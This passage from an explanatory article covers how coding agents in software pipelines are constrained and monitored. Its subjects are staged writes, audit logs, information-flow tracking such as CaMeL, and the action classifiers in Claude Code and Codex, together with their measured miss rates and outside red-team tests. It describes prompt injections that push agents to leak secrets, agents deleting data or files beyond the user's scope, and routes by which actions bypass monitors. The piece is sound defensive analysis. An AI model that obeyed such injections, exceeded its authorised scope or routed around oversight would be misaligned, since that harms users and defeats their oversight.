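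Maintainers declare in advance which types of change the agent can request, and how many of each. The October specification requires the final job to reject a whole batch if it exceeds the limit. If an agent requests 50 comments when the limit is one, the job posts none.

Suppose the maintainers allow the agent to post one comment and add two labels from an approved list, all on the issue that started the run. An attacker who opens an issue and takes complete control of the agent can make it post one comment and add two approved labels there. The attacker could have written the comment anyway, though not under the name of the project's bot. The attacker can't use the agent to edit code, publish a release or act on anyone else's issue.

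The guarantee is weaker for the reviewing agent, because an attacker wants to control its comment. A comment that wrongly describes a pull request as safe still has the right type, length and target. The specification lists this kind of content, which looks legitimate but doesn't suit the situation, as a remaining risk. Maintainers can require a person to approve the writing job before it runs, but that person then has to read the proposals.

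An agent that changes code can write to the working folder, and the October specification describes a tool server that holds a GitHub token and later runs Git in that folder. Settings planted there could make the server treat one repository as another. GitHub's defences include checking a compiler-produced list of known repositories, identifying a folder using only read-only Git commands, and checking the target against an allowlist before any push. The agent is still less separated from the component with write access than when it requests a label, because in that case the component reads only a short list of requests.

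The specification also covers a weakness like Cline's shared cache. GitHub now separates the memory that agents keep between runs by trust level. A run can use data from more trusted runs, but not from less trusted ones, such as those that read strangers' issues. The rule covers only this memory, so a project still has to keep its ordinary build caches away from any job that strangers can influence.

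Staging limits the agent as well as an attacker. During a run, the agent can't create an issue and then look at the result, or push a fix and wait to see whether the pipeline passes. GitHub provides temporary identifiers so that one proposed change can refer to another. For example, the agent can propose a comment on an issue that doesn't exist yet. Work that depends on GitHub's response to an earlier change has to wait for another run.

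These protections also depend on using the staged route. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they don't apply when a maintainer gives a job write permission directly or adds a custom job. Strict mode prevents the agent's job from having write permissions.

### What the logs record

Logs let maintainers find out what an agent did without relying on the agent's own account, though they don't prevent anything. In GitHub's system, the firewall logs network destinations, the proxy logs requests to the model, and the gateway logs tool calls and anything that integrity filtering removed. The system also saves the prompts, the proposed changes and any patch to the code.

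Much of this record comes from components outside the agent's container, so a hijacked agent can write a misleading final message but can't remove an attempted connection from the firewall's log. Blocked connections are also useful warnings, as are failed tool calls, which David C advises logging.

Logs could expose private data, because anyone who can read a public repository can usually read its workflow logs. Before uploading its files, the agent's job searches them for the exact value of each known secret and replaces all but the secret's first three characters. Like a pattern scanner, this search misses a key in an altered form, but that matters less when the agent never held the key.

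### Tracking data through a run

Integrity filtering checks each item when it arrives. A stricter approach tracks information throughout the run and restricts what the agent can do with it. GitHub Next bases its work on decentralised information flow control, a formal version of this idea.

Each piece of data carries two sets of tags. Secrecy tags record which private source it came from, and integrity tags record who has vouched for it. If *S* stands for secrecy tags and *I* for integrity tags, an agent can read an item only when

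*S*(item) ⊆ *S*(agent) and *I*(item) ⊇ *I*(agent).

In words, the agent must have clearance for every private source behind the item, and the item must be at least as trustworthy as the agent's minimum. For writing, both relations turn round:

*S*(destination) ⊇ *S*(agent) and *I*(destination) ⊆ *I*(agent).

An agent with clearance for a private repository carries that repository's secrecy tag. A public issue has no such tag, so the rule forbids the agent from writing there. The component that enforces the rule only compares sets of tags and does not interpret them. Separate components, which GitHub Next calls guards, each tag material from a particular source. GitHub can therefore add a source such as Jira, a task tracker, by writing a new guard without changing the enforcement component.

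The rule is strict because it treats everything the agent does after reading something as possibly affected by what it read. An agent with clearance for private code couldn't even post a harmless "thanks" on a public issue. GitHub Next notes that a research project called FIDES has taken a similar approach.

CaMeL, a design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tracks individual values instead. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL divides the work between two models:

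1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and extracts the two values. It can't call any tools.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the steps. It keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it, and checks every tool call against a security policy.

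An injection in the notes can't add a step that deletes Bob's files, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the notes. The injection could still make the quarantined model extract an attacker's address in place of Bob's. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can block the email or require the user's approval if the recipient has no right to read the document.

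Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That is a modest drop for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But AgentDojo contains no code repositories, and someone has to write the policies CaMeL enforces.

The labelling agent would suit this design well because its steps are the same every time: read the issue, choose a label from a list and apply it to that issue. An injection could still lead to the wrong label, since CaMeL protects the plan and the flow of data but doesn't ensure that the agent judges hostile text well.

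Fixing a bug is much harder to plan in advance. The agent has to read an error message before it can decide which file to open, and the contents of that file affect what it does next. The privileged model needs to see this material to choose sensible steps, but then an injection in the material can influence the plan again. The 77% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well CaMeL would work for an agent that writes code.

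### What a fixed rule can't decide

Suppose the maintainers also want their agent to close spam issues. They permit it to close up to ten issues per run and let it choose which ones. The system treats a run that closes ten genuine bug reports the same as one that closes ten spam issues. A lower limit would reduce the damage from a bad run but leave more spam open after a good one.

Deletion raises the same problem with higher stakes. A rule can forbid all deletions, or all deletions outside a test system, and either would have prevented the loss at PocketOS. But an agent whose task is to remove old storage volumes needs permission to delete some of them. A rule can check whether a volume has a certain name or has been idle for 30 days, but it can't check whether anyone still wants the data unless someone has recorded that in a form the rule can use.

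Narrow permissions reduce the number of cases in which this matters, but maintainers have good reasons to widen them. They might permit all forks because genuine contributors keep getting blocked, or a whole group of domains because one download failed. Each change fixes a real problem, but the rule then blocks fewer actions. At PocketOS, the token's permissions were so broad that they didn't stop the deletion.

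## Who judges a proposed action better, a model or a person?

Users of coding agents used to have to approve or reject each action that fixed rules didn't already permit. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer action classifiers that make these decisions instead.

In Anthropic's tests, its classifier was much better than people at stopping plainly dangerous commands. But in an independent test, classifiers approved most actions that went beyond what the user meant, usually because the user had never stated the limit.

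### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a tool call takes one of three routes:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own rules permit, unless a rule is so broad that it would let almost any code run. Auto mode ignores a rule that permits every Python command, for example.
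2. Edits to files inside the project's folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

In the example repository, a shell command that posts a review comment would go to the classifier, but an edit to the project's code wouldn't.

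The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) that works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most calls pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage would block a call, the model goes through the same material again in a slower second stage, reasoning through the case before deciding.

The instructions tell the classifier to judge what a command would do, however harmless it looks. If the agent runs a script it wrote, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. The classifier checks each call against more than 20 block rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for. The block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code, and bypassing review, for example by pushing straight to the main branch. The exceptions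 include installing packages the project already lists and pushing to the branch the agent is working on. Users can edit both lists and name the outside services they trust.

A user's request can authorise an action that a rule would otherwise block, but the classifier reads requests narrowly. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question.

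Some rules now override a user's clear request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which block sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A repository's settings file can't switch it on, so a newly downloaded project can't control how freely the agent works.

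### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations because they could mislead it, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It doesn't receive tool results because they can contain injected instructions. Suppose an agent reads a file containing an instruction to send the project's secrets to a web address, and the agent tries to obey. The instruction can't influence the classifier, which never receives the file, but the classifier can still detect that the user never asked the agent to send secrets anywhere.

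The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results, so if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

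Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts another way. The classifier's input now includes whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, which a filter lacked in the example of one push to two repositories. The input also includes the repository's current state when a command could discard uncommitted work.

The design depends on user messages coming from the user, which may not happen in a pipeline. If a workflow pastes the title of a stranger's issue into the agent's prompt, the title will presumably reach the classifier as part of the user's request. If the workflow has the agent fetch the issue through a tool instead, the text reaches the agent but not the classifier.

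### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually requires one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so it ends the process.

In the example repository, that would leave an issue unlabelled or a review missing, which is tolerable if the maintainers notice. A stranger could cause this on purpose, as with a filter that aborts the run, but if each issue has its own run, they would mostly disrupt the handling of their own issue.

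Retries can also leave people unsure what they have refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes one who refused several requests, then watched the agent continue another way and couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit.

### Error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions for the March 2026 launch. The counts below follow from its percentages.

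| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless call blocked | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous call allowed | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous call allowed | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it lets through five or six more of the 52 overeager actions and 39 more of the 1,000 leaks.

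The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. The classifier missed nine of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those might be harder for the classifier to catch as well.

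In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to. For example, it treats a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what people would otherwise do, so it matters how many of them carefully approve every action by hand. Anthropic considers it "arguably a regression" for those people, but a large improvement for people who had turned off permission checks.

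### How carefully people approve commands

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts according to the launch article, and 97% according to the August article. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. The rate alone doesn't prove this, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but a plan gives them more to disagree with.

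People's permission settings are more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. By June, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allowed an entire programming language, which is close to allowing everything.

Even attentive users often can't tell what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both). One prompt was a request to run `python3 setup.py`,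 which looks routine but executes whatever the file contains.

Anthropic then tested people directly by paying 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands, none of which ever ran.

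| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier caught 89.0%. Having a person review the commands the classifier let through would have stopped six more, raising the share caught to 89.6%. People rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch.

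Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which a pipeline can produce in a morning. The classifier's rejection rate stayed flat as sessions went on.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but there are other reasons for caution. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published the result as it made that product the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake. A developer might recognise the address of the company's live database, but a hired tester wouldn't. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action tends to look like a sensible next step. Anthropic gives no false-positive rates for the trial, so we can tell whether the model or the testers stopped more dangerous commands, but not which made better decisions overall.

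Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

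This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose the mode themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, says he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). If many people do the same, manual sessions contain riskier work than auto mode sessions.

### Auto-review for Codex

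Codex can act freely within its sandbox but must ask permission to do anything beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature, released in April 2026, that has a second Codex agent answer these requests in place of the user. The feature doesn't change the permissions themselves.

This reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. Its input includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up with read-only commands, but rarely does. The extra information makes it more likely to identify whose job an agent is about to cancel, but also more likely to encounter an injection in a tool result.

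If the reviewer denies a request, Codex must either take a substantially safer route or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied request, but the retry still goes through the reviewer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted a person for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

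OpenAI's published error rates also date from April. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection attacks that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Including attacks that involved deletion or tampering lowers the last figure to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

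OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is hard to compare with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI's cases are synthetic and Anthropic's are real. Anthropic's rate also comes from only 52 cases, so its confidence interval extends down to about 9%.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of auto mode. In one, a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on a set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement came mainly from more context about the environment, such as whether a repository is public.

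Trajectory Labs ran the second test in July, with 72 prompt-injection scenarios repeated ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 succeeded with Auto-review on, and 137 succeeded with full access and no review.

The zero is weak evidence about Anthropic's classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same Claude models with all permission checks off. Nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. Auto-review had more attacks left to stop, and attacks succeeded about 70% less often with it on. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these figures, and the scenarios involved operating a web browser, so neither result applies directly to a pipeline.

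The least favorable results come from a test that neither company commissioned. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 operations tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files and branches. Each task had a reference answer that listed exactly which objects the agent was allowed to change.

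In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the classifier approves.

Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of its agent's 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). The three classifiers also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions. Codex's and Qwen Code's classifiers blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the out-of-scope ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

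The obvious explanation for these failures is that, for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request stating whose objects the agent could change and where, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
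|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original rates differ slightly from those above because the classifiers' results vary from run to run. Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

A stronger model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

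These errors are not entirely the classifiers' fault, because nobody had given them the rule. But Anthropic's instructions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, and its list of actions to block includes cancelling a job that might belong to someone else. By that standard, the classifier should have treated actions involving a colleague's files as suspect.

The results also qualify those of the trial with paid testers, where the planted commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted. In these tasks, only the user knows the limit, so an attentive user could catch actions that no classifier can. Alternatively, the user could write the limit down. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits stated, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

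Stating an agent's limits is easier in a pipeline than on a laptop, because the maintainers write the task once and reuse it for every run. For example, they might write that the agent may close only issues opened in the past week by accounts with no history in the project. This instruction helps both the agent and the classifier, and a fixed rule could enforce most of it.

### Asking as a third option

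Auto mode and Auto-review first decide whether to allow an action, and involve the user only after repeated refusals or when the agent can't find a safe alternative. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue in *SAFETY SENTRY* that this fails to distinguish actions that are harmful whoever wants them from actions that are fine if the user meant them. Their guard model therefore chooses whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse.

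For each action, Safety Sentry gives a probability to each choice. If refusing is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

*q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask))

The guard executes the action if *q* is at least as high as a threshold, and asks otherwise. If the probabilities are 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, *q* is about 0.67, so the guard executes the action at a threshold of 0.65 and asks at 0.68. An operator can raise the threshold for a sensitive system without retraining the model, and no threshold turns a refusal into an approval. In the tests, the thresholds that gave the best balance were 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

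To train the guard, Chen and colleagues recorded agents working on live copies of office software, including a code-hosting service. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. On 1,436 test steps, the guard chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models. It asked in about 5% of the cases where it should have executed the action, and executed the action in about 5% of the cases where it should have asked. For Opus 4.7, these rates were 14% and 15%.

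The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled the same way, whereas the general models were given only a written prompt. On an email service that was not in Safety Sentry's training data, the gap shrank to four percentage points, 85% against 81%.

Asking too often would also bring back the problem that asking is supposed to solve. At a 5% rate, 10,000 harmless calls would produce about 500 questions, while auto mode blocked 40 in Anthropic's test. The test steps were probably harder than ordinary work, so the real number should be lower. But an unattended pipeline has nobody to answer questions immediately, so "ask" has to mean holding the action until a maintainer reviews it, just as a staged write can wait for approval.

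### Review at a gate

A permission prompt interrupts a developer during a task and shows one command. Review at a gate comes later, when a person has to approve a finished change before the project merges it, or a release before the pipeline deploys it. The reviewer sees the whole change, can run tests on it, and makes one decision, whereas permission prompts might have required fifty during a session.

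People seem to review an agent's code more carefully than its proposed actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so awareness doesn't seem to be enough. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and the answers are self-reports that don't measure which problems developers catch.

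Careful review can also fail. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. They also cite a study in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it was correct. None of this research measured how many deliberately planted dangerous changes reviewers caught, so there is no figure for gates to compare with the testers' 13.6%.

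Software companies are also handing part of this job to models. In July, the software developer Simon Willison interviewed two members of the Claude Code team and published the transcript as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Cat Wu said a designated owner still reviews every change to the most critical code by hand, while an automated reviewer alone checks many changes to the outer parts of the product. The team began with human review of everything and, over more than six months, dropped it only for files where the automated reviewer was catching every issue. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the reviewer's test set.

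OpenAI found that models reviewing code often missed how a change affected the rest of the codebase when they were given only the changed lines, so it gave its own reviewer access to the whole repository and the ability to run code. This makes the reviewer more useful, but also turns it into an agent like the one in the example, which reads text from outsiders and can use tools.

Some users of auto mode still have a person check the example's second task. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding, according to Vorwerck. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he reads each review before it goes out. At the healthcare company Garner Health, an engineering manager set auto mode never to approve messages to other people.

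A gate can block only actions that have to pass through it. The deletion at PocketOS took effect during the agent's session, with no merge for anyone to refuse, and a reviewer who reads a pull request won't find out that the agent leaked a key while writing it. One way to extend review to such effects is to undo bad commands. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approvers in a harness that rolls back any command they block, so they can consider what the command did before deciding. Rollback can restore files on the runner, but it can't retrieve data that has already left it.

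### A check that can be wrong

A security boundary should hold no matter how often an attacker tries to cross it, and an action classifier doesn't meet that standard. Suppose an attacker can redirect the agent, and each harmful call has a 7% chance of getting past the classifier, the miss rate in Apollo's tests. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one of ten calls through. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker on a public repository can keep trying, which is why David C prefers safeguards that don't rely on a language model.

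OpenAI acknowledges that its own product, Auto-review, has limits. Its testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to offer "deterministic guarantees". They add that Auto-review can't be relied on to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look benign.

The makers reply that the realistic alternative is worse. Willison told the Claude Code team that he still mostly ran the agent with no permission checks and felt guilty about it. Cat Wu conceded that auto mode "doesn't catch 100% of things", but said that the risk of injections and data leaks was far lower than with the average human reviewer. OpenAI says that Codex users respond to constant prompts by switching to full access or writing very broad rules. After GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted some users' files, OpenAI's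 Thibault Sottiaux said that the most common circumstances included full access with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review on (quoted in Willison, 2026).

That reply is convincing for a developer at a keyboard but much less so for an unattended pipeline, where no one is clicking through prompts and the maintainers can set narrow permissions once for a task that hardly changes. The case for a classifier there depends on how it compares with fixed rules rather than with a tired person.

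A classifier can still help with the decisions the rules leave open. If the rules let the agent close up to ten issues per run, a classifier could flag a run that is about to close ten detailed bug reports as spam. If it wrongly allows a closure, a maintainer can reopen the issue. But if the agent could delete the repository's releases, one mistake could do lasting damage, and the maintainers would do better to remove that permission than to rely on the classifier. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI similarly advises adjusting the sandbox first, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them.

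## Does every action pass through the control?

A classifier's miss rate covers only the actions that reach the classifier. Even an accurate control can't block an action that bypasses it. When the reviewing agent in the example runs the project's tests, the harness can check the command that starts them. The tests may then open files and network connections without sending the harness any further requests for approval.

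### Four positions for a check

A tool gateway sits between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. The harness's own permission check runs earlier, when the model requests a tool. A policy engine inside the agent's process checks a tool's arguments against written rules just before the tool runs. A fourth control can sit in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and examine system calls, which are the requests programs must make to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network.

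| Position | What it can read | What it can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | The name, arguments and headers of each tool request sent through it | Shell commands, file edits, and tools that don't use the gateway |
| Harness check | The tool's name, its arguments and the session so far | What a command does once it has started |
| In-process engine | The exact values of the arguments | What a command does once it has started and, in some designs, the tool's name and the session |
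| Kernel | File paths, network addresses, and which program started which | The tool call or task behind an operation, and the content of the data |

Gateways, such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April, are the most common product. Microsoft promises "OS-level security" in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), but its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a better basis for planning, describes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware" that doesn't isolate anything at the operating-system level.

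The same document lists things the toolkit misses even when every tool call goes through it. The toolkit checks each call separately, so if the rules permit reading a database and posting to Slack, an agent can post the customer list to a public channel. It logs what the agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. It also doesn't track which credentials the agent holds.

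### Fifteen routes to an effect

The most systematic comparison of these positions is *guardscope*, published in November 2026 by Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and defined eight arrangements of controls: no controls, three versions of a gateway, a harness check, a harness check plus a gateway, an in-process engine, and a kernel-level control.

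For each route and arrangement, they worked out whether the action would pass through the control ("checked"), miss it ("bypassed"), or fail because something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it ("prevented"). Some results depend on how the system is set up. The harness check and the in-process engine had the same results, so they share a column here.

| Route | Basic gateway | Harness check or in-process engine | Kernel |
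|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | Yes | No |
| A file or network operation by the harness's own process | No | No | Yes |
| A program that a tool call starts | No | Yes | Yes |
| A direct network connection | No | No | Yes |
| A request passed through a local helper service | No | No | Yes |
| A call to a tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A call to a tool server running as a child process | No | Yes | Yes |
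| A call to a tool server over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes |
| A tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work handed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| A job handed to a scheduler | No | No | Depends |
| A process that outlives its tool call | No | No | Yes |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | No | No | Yes |
| A request to a tool server that isn't a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
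| A request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | Yes |
| **Routes always checked** | **1** | **5** | **13** |

Putting every tool server behind the gateway raises its count from one to three. Adding a gateway to a harness check leaves the count at five, because both check the same calls. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls above the kernel adds information but not coverage. That seems slightly too strong, since their table shows a gateway catching some calls that one tool makes to another, and it should still catch them when a harness check is added.

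These figures count routes and don't measure what share of an agent's actions, or of the risk, each route accounts for. A labelling agent, for example, might use one route for nearly everything it does. The list also depends on judgement, because the researchers drew it up in discussion with two AI models, each of which proposed its own list and reviewed the others.

The harness figure may be too low for some products. According to the study, a harness check misses actions that take the second route, such as edits made with Claude Code's file-editing tools. But Anthropic says those tools follow Claude Code's permission rules, and a University of Vermont guide likewise explains that the rules apply to every tool before it runs.

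### Why wider coverage brings less context

When the agent reads a file, a gateway that handles the call receives a `read_file` request with the file's path. The harness check can also use the conversation that led to the request. The kernel receives only a request from some process to open that path. A test or an unrelated program opening the file would make much the same request, so a kernel-level control also has to distinguish the agent's operations from everything else on the machine.

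Authorisation often depends on context that the control lacks. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor at the system boundary but acknowledges that the monitor can only approximate where an instruction came from and can't specify the user's intent in advance. The monitor therefore holds doubtful effects until it can resolve them.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the standing instructions for agents in 64 popular repositories. Of the instructions that a control could test against files or system activity, 74% depended on facts about the project or the task. For example, a control can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" without knowing which command runs the tests. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, has an agent supply these facts as rules.

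An agent that has read the repository writes the rule, and ActPlane turns it into a check in the kernel. ActPlane also uses labels, much like GitHub Next's secrecy tags, to track data between operations, so a rule can stop a process that has read a file of secrets from connecting to an outside address. The agent can add rules while it works but can't weaken those in force before it started.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 simulated coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. It detected 77% of the violations, while three controls at the tool-call level detected 34% to 40%. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts and other files that the agent ran, where the tool call itself looked harmless. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that broke no rule, compared with 24 to 28 for each of the other three controls.

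When ActPlane explained its refusals, the agent went on to comply in 98% of the cases where ActPlane detected a violation. Without explanations, ActPlane detected almost as many violations, but the agent complied in only 31% of those cases. The checks slowed a replay of typical agent work by about 2% and a demanding software build by at most 8.4%.

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, instead give the context to a language model. Their system pauses system calls that its fixed rules and earlier decisions don't cover. The model then judges whether each call is safe and necessary, given the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's reason for making it. In one test, a tool that checked a patch as advertised also tried to delete a system file. The system blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

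In the developers' own tests, the success rate across 340 attacks fell from 99.4% to 10.6%, so 36 attacks still succeeded. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The judging model also reads the agent's stated reasons, which Anthropic withholds from its auto mode classifier because they could mislead it.

### What the runs measured

Toyoda and colleagues also tested their predictions on working systems. A test program made a real harness carry out the same 15 actions under each arrangement, with no language model choosing them. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. The researchers checked the control's log against this record and counted a denial only if the record showed that the action had not taken place.

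The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls to a child process, operations by the harness's own process, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 routes, including every "depends", come from analysis alone.

Seven of the actions were tool calls. The harness check and the in-process engine checked all seven but none of the other eight, which wrote files, started processes, used the network or accessed credentials outside the tool-call channel. Adding a gateway to the harness check didn't change this. The basic gateway checked only the tool calls made over HTTP. These results matched the predictions.

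All four routes are among the 13 that a kernel-level control could check, so ActPlane could in principle have checked all 15 actions. It checked only seven, allowing six and denying one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message, because a kernel-level product covers an operation only if its developers have attached a check, called a hook, to that kind of event. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that the researchers tried.

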